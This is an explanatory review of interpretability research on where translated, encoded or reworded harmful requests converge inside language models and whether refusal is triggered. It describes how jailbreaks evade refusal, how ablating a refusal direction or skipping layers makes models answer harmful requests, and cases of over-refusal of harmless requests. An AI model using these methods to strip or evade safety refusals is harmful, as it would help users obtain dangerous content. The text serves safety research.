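# Where rephrased harmful requests converge inside language models, and whether refusal follows

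## What does it mean for two wordings of a request to converge inside a model?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Companies that offer them as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Refusal often depends on the wording. A model may refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in another language, in a code, in the past tense or in verse. If the answer is on topic, the model recovered what the request was about but still did not refuse. To explain this, researchers study where in the network's computation different wordings of a request come to share an internal representation, and whether refusal depends on that representation or on an earlier one. This work requires access to a model's weights, so most of it uses open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to about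 70 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger commercial systems.

The question grew out of a study of model behaviour, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are altered prompts that draw an on-topic answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. The first reason, competing objectives, is that training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. When a request comes in a form that only pretraining covered, the model answers it competently instead of refusing. The study tested the leading models of spring 2023. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of 32 harmful requests in plain English, and 34 percent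 when request and reply both used a standard text encoding. For Claude v1.3 the figures were 0 and 38 percent.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger would not achieve this. Mismatched generalization is a claim about training data, so it does not specify where in the network refusal fails. The weights of the tested models were proprietary, and Wei and colleagues left the internal mechanism to later research.

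### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the running vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state at layer ℓ as

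h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h(0) is the token's initial vector. This running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention in these models works only backwards, so a token's vector can't include information from later tokens, and the whole request is first available at its last token. Experimenters therefore often measure there, or at the few formatting tokens between the request and the reply. Information also moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention in layer 10 can use the output of layers 1 to 9, at the current token and earlier ones. If the meaning of an encoded request takes shape only at layer 25, no component in layer 10 can respond to it during the same forward pass.

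Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights on smaller, chosen datasets so that the model follows instructions, helps with harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed both stages in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral content were in place by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees rather than replacing them. The refusal direction, which separates states that lead to refusal from states that lead to an answer, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. This is consistent with refusal being added late to a model that already represents the content, though the evidence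 comes from a single model.

### Two meanings of depth

Depth can refer to layers or to time. A model writes a reply one token at a time, running the text so far through all its layers for each token. An "early" event may occur in layer 5 of 32 or at the third word of the reply. "Shallow" has the same two meanings, and Reblitz-Richardson adds a third by calling refusal shallow because a small edit removes it.

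The two kinds of depth interact. A late layer's output can get back to an early layer only through generated text. If a model writes out the decoded version of a request, the next pass starts from plain words at layer 1. Time can also work against refusal. Wei and colleagues argued that once a reply has begun, pretraining strongly favours continuing it over abruptly reversing. Researchers usually measure convergence across layers within the pass that processes the request.

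### How researchers measure convergence

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model with 32 layers receives an English request for a soup recipe, the same request in Welsh, and an English question about train times.

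| Invented values | Same request, two languages | Two requests, one language |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At layer 4 the states mostly reflect the language, and at layer 16 they mostly reflect what the user wants. If both cosines change linearly between those layers, they cross at layer 10. This is the convergence layer, from which versions of one request are more similar to each other than to other requests in the same form.

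Two wordings can converge inside a model and still be represented quite differently. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), multilingual models keep language-specific information alongside shared structure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, located some of this information. In layers where one metric showed the most sharing, a classifier could no longer tell languages apart using the few directions with the most variation, but it still could using the remaining directions, with 96 to 99 percent accuracy.

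Real cosines need a correction before they can be interpreted like the invented ones, because all the states in a layer share a large component. Holmström and colleagues measured mean cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between randomly chosen states in 21 models. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. The shared component also grows with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 the length of the mean vector rises from 35 to 379 across the layers, while the typical distance from it shrinks from about 0.8 to 0.3 of that length. A raw cosine can therefore rise from layer to layer with no gain in shared meaning. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*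 (2026) describes such a case, where the model seemed to squeeze all its states into a small region instead of bringing translations in particular together.

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean before computing the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses h(x) = h_raw(x) − h̄, where h̄ is the mean over the texts being compared. When the texts are in two languages, a single mean over all of them removes what every text has in common. Subtracting a separate mean for each language also removes the constant offset of that language, which makes translations look more alike than they are in the model's own states.

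Length is another source of error. Many studies average the vectors of all the tokens in a text before taking the cosine, and averaging cancels what is peculiar to single tokens while keeping the common component. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that two unrelated texts of m and n tokens have an expected cosine of about

1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n)),

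where r compares the variation between tokens with the squared length of the common vector. With r at about 41, the value that follows from the settings of their simulation, two unrelated texts of 10 tokens come out at 0.20 and two of 100 tokens at 0.71. This matters for translation, since the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. Subtracting the mean removes the false similarity between unrelated texts. Long translations would still look closer than short ones, because averaging cancels more of the noise in both, so careful studies also match texts for length.

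Mitra and Kumar accept that convergence exists. They recommend centered kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of states with the pattern within another. By that measure, translations in Mistral-7B converge almost completely. Holmström and colleagues are less favourable towards it. In their comparison, its values hardly differed between models and had almost no relation to how well training in English carried over to other languages (a rank correlation of 0.14). A score based on how often a state's nearest neighbours come from other languages had a correlation of 0.90. Neither result establishes which score best captures shared meaning, but a claim of convergence based on only one metric is weak.

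Clustering scores, such as the silhouette score, handle many requests at once. *LASA* (2026) groups each layer's states once by meaning and once by language, then compares how well each grouping fits. The language grouping fits better in the early layers, the meaning grouping in the middle, and the language grouping again as the model prepares its output.

All these measures concern overall similarity, and harmfulness may be a small part of what a state encodes. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 can still differ by 0.6 along a single direction. So the English version of a request might have a component of 0.6 along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, while a translation that has "converged" with it has none. A probe, which is a small classifier, can test for harmfulness directly. Researchers can train one on harmful and harmless English requests at one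 layer and then apply it to Welsh ones. If it sorts them correctly, the model encodes harm along much the same direction in both languages at that layer. If it fails, the model may not encode harm in the Welsh requests, or may encode it along a direction the probe never learned. Even a successful probe needs a control, because Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes reached 100 percent accuracy even on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes dropped to chance only when he tested them on a topic left out of training, where the probes trained on real labels kept 91 to 100 percent accuracy.

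### A readable property need not be used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in the model. In Frank's earlier work, probes identified politically sensitive prompts in four models with 94 to 99 percent accuracy, yet one model produced propaganda in 94 percent of its outputs while another gave accurate answers in 88 percent. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for simple errors. A probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 percent of the trials in which the model had given a wrong one.

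In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the information that a probe reads from its internal state to tell whether a statement is true. They split the state into thousands of features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models, where swapping some middle-layer states changed the model's answer although a probe could read little from them.

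Finding out what a model uses therefore takes an intervention. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on request A, stores an internal state, runs it on request B with the stored state in place of B's own, and lets the computation continue. Barez and colleagues give a standard score for the effect:

(patched result − result for B) / (result for A − result for B).

Suppose a model refuses A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and patching raises refusals of B to 70 percent. The score is 60/80, or 0.75, so the patched state accounts for three quarters of the difference. Two related tests are ablation, which removes a component or direction, and steering, which adds a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used both on 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction largely stopped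 the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work through pathways the model does not normally use, and that success with one direction does not rule out others. Swapping a state also does not, by itself, show what information the state contained. The most informative experiments vary what is swapped. Reblitz-Richardson swapped larger and larger parts of the moral representation between matched requests in OLMo-3. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at that of a single harm direction. This suggests that much of what OLMo-3 demonstrably represents is not used in refusal, whereas refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broad moral content.

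### Four things that can happen to a rephrased request

In the invented 32-layer model, the refusal-deciding layers, where changing the internal state still changes whether the model refuses, might be layers 12 to 18. Different wordings would not necessarily converge before layer 12. In the Llama and Gemma models of *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), safety-related features overlap most across languages in the middle layers, while the safety signal peaks in late layers.

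The meaning may form in time and be available to refusal, which then works as it does in English. It may form in time without leading to refusal; this is the weak-link explanation of a successful rephrasing. It may form after layer 18, too late to affect the decision but early enough to shape an answer, which is the late-meaning explanation. Or it may never form, and then the model can neither refuse for the right reason nor help. Each case leaves different traces:

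| When the meaning forms | Harm probe at layer 12 | Harm probe after layer 18 | Reply to the harmful request | Reply to a harmless request in the same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time, and used | Detects harm | Detects harm | Refusal | Help |
| In time, not used (weak link) | Detects harm | Detects harm | Answer | Help |
| Too late (late meaning) | Finds nothing | Detects harm | Answer | Help |
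| Never | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Confusion, or refusal of the odd form | The same |

The easiest case to spot from outside a model is the one in which it never works out what the request means. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91 percent of the harmful requests when request and reply were encoded, and it failed on a harmless question in the same encoding. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses. A model may also refuse whatever looks strange, and someone who counts only refusals would mistake that for safety. The harm gap avoids this error by subtracting the refusal rate on matched harmless requests in the same form from the refusal rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses 40 percent of harmful Welsh requests and 38 percent of harmless ones has a harm gap of two percentage points, which means that harm accounts for hardly any of its refusals.

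It is harder to tell a weak link from late meaning, because both end in a fluent answer. Probe readings at layer 12 should differ between the two, but a probe may find nothing there because it uses the wrong direction, and a signal it detects in later layers may not be meaning. Frank found such a late signal for requests in a substitution cipher, and he cautions that it could reflect formal processing of the cipher rather than recovery of the request.

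A sharper test is to patch in only the component along the harm direction from the plain English request, at layer 12 or just below. If the late-meaning explanation is right, this supplies what was missing, and refusals should return. If the weak-link explanation is right, the harm component is already there, so copying it should change little, whereas steering along the refusal direction should restore refusal. Copying the entire layer-18 state would probably restore refusal under either explanation, because that state already contains the signal to refuse.

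The two explanations also lead to different predictions when wordings are compared. If late meaning is right, then among the wordings a model can answer, those that converge at later layers should draw fewer refusals, and training that moves convergence below layer 12 should help. If the problem is a weak link, earlier convergence should not help once the harm is present in time for refusal, and training would have to strengthen the step from harm to refusal. A model could have both problems, with late meaning for ciphers and a weak link for translations. A harm component at half its usual strength at layer 12 would fit either explanation.

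## Where in the network is refusal decided?

In the invented 32-layer model, refusal depended on layers 12 to 18. Real models have no such clear band, and researchers who write about a "refusal layer" may mean any of three layers. The extraction layer is the one that yields the most effective refusal direction. The last open layer is the deepest layer where an intervention can still change whether the model refuses. The wording layer is where the model prepares the words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

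The late-meaning explanation depends on which of these marks the last point at which refusal can be decided. If the meaning of an encoded request forms at layer 15, it comes too late to affect a decision made at layer 12, but early enough to affect one made at layer 21. Plainly worded requests are the best way to locate this point, because the model interprets them easily and only the refusal is in question.

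### A refusal direction from two averages

Most later work builds on the method of Arditi and colleagues, but their study is now dated. The newest models they tested were the 2024 versions of Llama-3, and later researchers have revised their main claim, that a single direction controls refusal.

They began by running each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer ℓ, and at each position i among the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply, they computed a difference of means:

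r(ℓ, i) = (mean of h(ℓ, i) over the harmful instructions) − (mean of h(ℓ, i) over the harmless instructions),

where h(ℓ, i) is the residual stream. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single instructions, such as their topics, and the subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common. A model with 32 layers and five formatting tokens yields 160 of these vectors.

To test a vector, they removed it or added it. Removal deletes a state's component along the direction:

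h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, the state (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). They did this at every layer and every token, so that no layer could write the direction back. Addition, h′ = h + r, also covered all tokens, but only in the layer that r came from.

They then chose one vector per model, using 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. These models open most refusals with the same few tokens, so the probability of those tokens at the start of the reply served as a quick measure of refusal. The chosen vector was the one whose removal lowered this measure most on harmful instructions, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those instructions almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 percent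 of the layers.

| Model | Layer chosen (counting from 0) | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3-70B | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Qwen-72B | 62 of 80 | 78% |

These are extraction layers, and they give limited evidence about the last open layer. The removal test cannot locate it, because it acts on every layer at once. Addition gives only a lower bound. If adding a vector at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B produces a refusal, the layers above can still turn that vector into one, so refusal was open at layer 12 and may have stayed open well beyond it. This evidence is weak in Llama-3-70B, because the chosen vector only just met the condition for addition, with a score of 0.126 against 7.681 in the 8B model.

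The 80 percent rule also affected the results. Arditi and colleagues excluded the layers closest to the output because an experimenter can stop refusals there simply by keeping the model from writing "I". In Qwen-72B, the rule allowed layers up to 63 and the highest-scoring candidate came from layer 62, so a deeper one might have scored better.

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and thought their method was probably not the best available. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. This is hard to settle because, in one of their examples, adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, and the refusal described the information as potentially dangerous.

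### Several directions instead of one

A difference of means gives only one vector per layer and position, so it cannot find several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it produced refusals, removing it produced answers, and removing it on harmless instructions changed little. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, these vectors worked about as well as the difference of means, or better, and lowered the models' scores less on a test of truthfulness.

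They then looked for whole regions of working directions. Their search produced perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also controls refusal. Such a region is a cone. With two vectors it is the wedge between two arrows. When they drew 256 directions at random from each cone, they found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions, and this happened sooner in small models.

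A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many similar changes in the activations. Perpendicular directions don't rule this out, because the layers mix their inputs non-linearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and they found several that met this stricter standard. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed refusal more, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the search used the same target replies for every direction, which may have made them more alike than necessary.

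This work makes the extraction layer look less important. For many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most difference-of-means vectors had side effects too large to pass the selection, whereas the search could find a usable direction at whichever layer the experimenter chose. The extraction layer therefore depends partly on the method, because difference-of-means needs a layer where the two averages differ in little besides refusal.

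### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Comparing harmful and harmless instructions has a more basic problem. Models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so a difference between the two could reflect harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harm from refusal by studying plainly worded instructions of two kinds, harmful ones that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

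Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the entire prompt, after the formatting tokens. The whole instruction is available at both positions, but they had noticed that models sometimes stopped refusing when the closing formatting tokens were missing, which suggested that processing at those tokens affects refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines two kinds of exception: harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model answered had a state like those of other harmful instructions. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, and the same instruction had a state like those of harmless instructions that the model answered. The paper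 also compares neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in all the models.

The final position might also encode harm, but incorrectly in the exceptions because the model misjudged them. Zhao and colleagues answered this objection with a steering test. They took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. They then asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. They used this design because the right answer for a harmless instruction is "No", which resembles a refusal.

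| Instruction | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harm direction changes the verdict both ways, as a representation of harm should. The refusal direction yields "No" whatever the instruction is. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it leaves the model's judgement of harm intact and only triggers refusing words. The first claim has weaker support than the second, because a push towards "No" would hide any change in the model's judgement of a harmless instruction, and the last row shows that the push occurs. The test does establish that the two directions are different, since they have opposite effects on the same harmless instruction.

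In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1. But adding the harm direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse them, so harm feeds into refusal. The link can also fail, however. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from Qwen2's own harm signal and tested it on harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasion. The classifier caught 75 percent of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8 percent. Training models further to accept harmful instructions left the harm signal almost unchanged. The weak-link explanation predicts both results.

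A "harm" direction measured at the last token of the instruction may largely detect punctuation if most of the harmful examples end in a word and most of the harmless ones in a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction this way in models from 75 separate pretraining runs, and traced the readings in 71 of them to which token the instruction ended with. When the comparison was restricted to instructions with the same ending, the harm readings of models trained on the same recipe agreed about as well as their refusal readings did, with a correlation of 0.74, so some real signal probably remains. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are less vulnerable to this problem than their grouping results, since steering along a direction that only detects punctuation should not change a model's judgment of whether an instruction is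 harmful.

These results don't yet locate refusal in a layer, because they separate harm recognition from refusal by token position. They do suggest that the model registers harm at the end of the instruction and that attention then carries the information to the formatting tokens, where refusal forms. Arditi and colleagues had observed part of this transfer in Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention heads (the units that make up an attention step) that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction at the last token drew mainly on the instruction.

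*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, taking both from the same two positions. The directions are most alike around layer 12, move apart in layers 20 to 28, and are close to perpendicular at layer 27. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. That direction may well be a blend of harm and refusal, which would explain the answer about yoga.

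### What the later layers contribute

If harm and refusal separate only in later layers, those layers may help turn one into the other. Researchers can test this with models that let individual tokens skip layers to save computation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examined one such model, FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can skip any of layers 17 to 32. An experimenter can run the same prompt through it with and without a given layer.

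Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to detect harmful prompts from the model's internal state at the prompt's final token. At layer 16, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 94.6 percent of the time. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts still received a harmful answer even though the layer 20 probe had already classified them as dangerous. A readable harm signal halfway up the network therefore did not lead to refusal for almost a third of the prompts.

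They next changed whether a single later layer ran while the model was reading the prompt. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers. In one case, skipping layer 21 made the model write a fake news report about a government disaster that it had otherwise refused to write. Running a layer that the model would have skipped restored one refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change, so about 3 percent of the refusals tested were reversed. For most prompts, no single late layer determines whether the model refuses. Either refusal is already decided by then, or several layers contribute to it and the rest are sufficient when one is skipped. Skipping layers one at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

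Larger changes had larger effects. FlexiDepth, which skips some late layers, gave harmful answers to 11.9 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Running all the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt cut this to 5.0 percent, while running them only as it wrote the reply gave 13.2 percent. So the late layers matter mostly for how the model processes the request. But running them only during reading also raised refusals of harmless requests in another test from 12.0 to 27.6 percent, so part of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind. With the layers running in both phases, harmful answers stayed at 5.0 percent and refusals of harmless requests fell to 7.2 percent.

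Li and Harris also restored layers one at a time, using prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised requests. Restoring layer 18 or 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced the share of harmful answers from 50.0 to 21.9 percent. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9 percent, and restoring layer 32 had no effect.

These experiments place the last open layer well above the extraction layer of 12, but they used an altered model. FlexiDepth answers about three times as many HarmBench requests as the original Llama, so the 62 prompts may overstate how often the original model registers harm and then fails to refuse. FlexiDepth's layer skipping partly causes the weak link between registering harm and refusing.

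In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied an unaltered model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers. They split its internal states into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to match each feature to a recognisable concept. At layers 9, 20 and 31, they removed the 250 features that best distinguished harmful from neutral prompts. A language model then judged Gemma's replies to 20 harmful requests, all of which it had refused before the change.

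| Layer | What the leading features respond to | Rise in compliance (scale of 0 to 5) | Still refused | Deflected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects, chemical reactions | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | A mixture, including illegal drug sales and warnings about medication | 0.85 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | Apologies, expressions of regret, safety warnings | 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

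Layer 9 carries features of the content, but removing them makes almost no difference to refusal. By layer 31 the leading features concern the wording of refusals. Removing them has nearly the same average effect on refusal as at layer 20, but more of the lost refusals become deflections, such as remarks that a request is dangerous, and fewer become replies that neither refuse nor deflect. The removal at layer 31 also weakens refusals to reveal the model's hidden instructions, which the same operation at layer 20 hardly affects. That makes sense if different kinds of refusal share their wording late in the network. The experiment used only 20 prompts, so the gap between 25 and 10 percent is three replies, and it covered only three of the network's 42 layers.

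The division between deciding to refuse and wording the refusal is not strict, because a direction that looks like a switch for refusal in the middle of the network also influences how the refusal sounds. At layer 20, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-minus-neutral direction to prompts about the model's hidden instructions, which the model was already refusing. It kept refusing most of them, but its use of words and phrases about danger and prohibition rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. Some of the increase comes from stock phrases like "I cannot provide", which their word list counts.

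### How late is too late?

Two models have figures for more than one kind of refusal layer.

| Model | Extraction layer | Refusal still open at | Wording layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | 12 (Arditi and colleagues) | 21, for a few prompts in a layer-skipping version (Li and Harris) | No figure |
| Gemma-2-9B, 42 layers | 20, the best of four layers for adding a direction (Khindkar and Povarova) | 31 | 31 |

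A study that assumes refusal is decided by the extraction layer will therefore tend to overcount requests whose meaning forms too late to affect the decision. In Llama-3-8B, a request whose meaning forms at layer 15 would seem to be three layers too late, even though some refusals can still change at layer 21.

The last open layer errs in the other direction. A late change may insert or delete a finished decision, as the copied layer-18 state does in the invented model, even if no later layer uses the request. For example, adding the vector for a refusal's first word in the final layer could produce a refusal. A meaning that forms late can lead to refusal only if some layer above it still reads harm and writes refusal in response. Patching only the harm component, one layer at a time, would find the last layer that does this. Failures at the deepest layers would need careful interpretation,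 because steering can also fail by breaking the text. In Gemma-2-9B, additions at layers 25, 28 and 31 produced degenerate output at strengths that caused no such problem at layer 20.

The evidence gives rough bounds for Llama-3-8B. Lower layers had already written the difference that Arditi and colleagues extracted at layer 12, so refusal begins to form below that layer. In the layer-skipping version, layers 18 and 20 still mattered a good deal while the model read the prompt, and layers 23 and 32 hardly did. A harmful meaning that first appears at layer 15 would miss the layers that start the refusal but could still reach some that strengthen it, so refusal would be less likely but still possible. A meaning that first appears after the low twenties probably comes too late to trigger refusal.

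## At what depth do translations of the same request merge?

The bounds on refusal in Llama-3-8B come from requests in plain English. Whether a translated request can still trigger refusal depends partly on the depth at which the model represents its meaning. In the open models measured so far, the representations of a request's translations are most similar near the middle of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity peaks at layer 14 of 32. The representations merge only partially, and the depth at which they do varies with the model, the language and how the model splits text into tokens.

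### Grouping by language and by request

The figure for Llama-3.1-8B comes from *LASA*, which measures clustering with the silhouette score. For a single point, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the point's mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 when a point sits well inside its group and turns negative when another group is closer.

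At some middle layer, the English soup request from the earlier example might be at distance 1 from its Welsh translation and distance 4 from the English question about trains. If the groups are requests, then a = 1 and b = 4, so the English soup request scores 0.75. If the groups are languages, it shares a group with the train question, so a = 4 and b = 1, and the score is −0.75. In an early layer the distances might be reversed, which would swap the two scores.

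*LASA* averages s over all the states in a layer, once with the states grouped by language and once by request. The printed formula for the request grouping mistakenly numbers the groups from 1 to the number of languages. It should number them up to the number of requests, because each group holds one request in every language. The "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where the request score most exceeds the language score.

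| Model | Layers | Bottleneck | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 29 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 66% |

The language grouping fits better towards either end of the network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result hardly changed when Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, replaced GPT-4o as the translator. Model size has no consistent effect on the bottleneck's position. The bottleneck moves towards the input as Qwen2.5 models get larger, but towards the output as Qwen3 models get larger.

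Unlike raw cosines, a silhouette score computed with Euclidean distance is unaffected by the large component that all states share, because adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the distances between them. But the score depends on the test set, because b uses the distance to the nearest other group. A set with many similar requests will have lower request scores than a set with a few very different ones.

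The bottleneck is also where convergence peaks, and convergence may begin several layers earlier. Later components could use the shared meaning from that point on. For the timing of refusal, layer 14 is therefore better treated as a late estimate of the convergence layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Does the middle of the network work in English?

Clustering shows that translations of the same request converge, but it doesn't show whether they do so in a space that favours no language or whether the model in effect translates everything into English first.

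The English reading goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?*, in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the Llama-2 models. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion into next-token probabilities, to the vector at an earlier layer. The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The tasks had one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the 80-layer 70B model, the logit lens gave no sensible answer in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which became the more probable one only in the last ten layers.

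Wendler and colleagues proposed that this pattern arises because the middle layers represent concepts, rather than because the model translates into English and back. In their account, the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because almost 90 percent of Llama-2's training text was English. Up to about layer 70, most of the state pointed in directions that had little to do with any output word, and the logit lens misses anything in those directions.

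If so, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that language, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that it does in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, English continuations were more probable than Chinese ones from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, English text passed through states closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens closest to its middle states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM represented English sentences and their Chinese translations more similarly than unrelated pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can therefore share meaning between languages without routing it through one of them.

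Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models from scratch on five languages. English made up between 90 and 20 percent of the text, and one further model saw no English at all. They split each model's computation into features and scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the languages:

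H = −(sum over languages of p log p),

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls in a given language. After rescaling, a feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one active in a single language scores 0. In the 12-layer models the average score rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6.

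Part of the apparent preference for English also comes from the logit lens itself. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several probes to the same internal states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One probe ignored output words and compared each state with the regions of activation space that different languages usually occupy. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1, this geometric probe favoured the languages of the task, while the logit lens still showed a good deal of English. Results also varied by model. Llama-2 kept giving English words a high probability, whereas Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model, moved to the intended language sooner.

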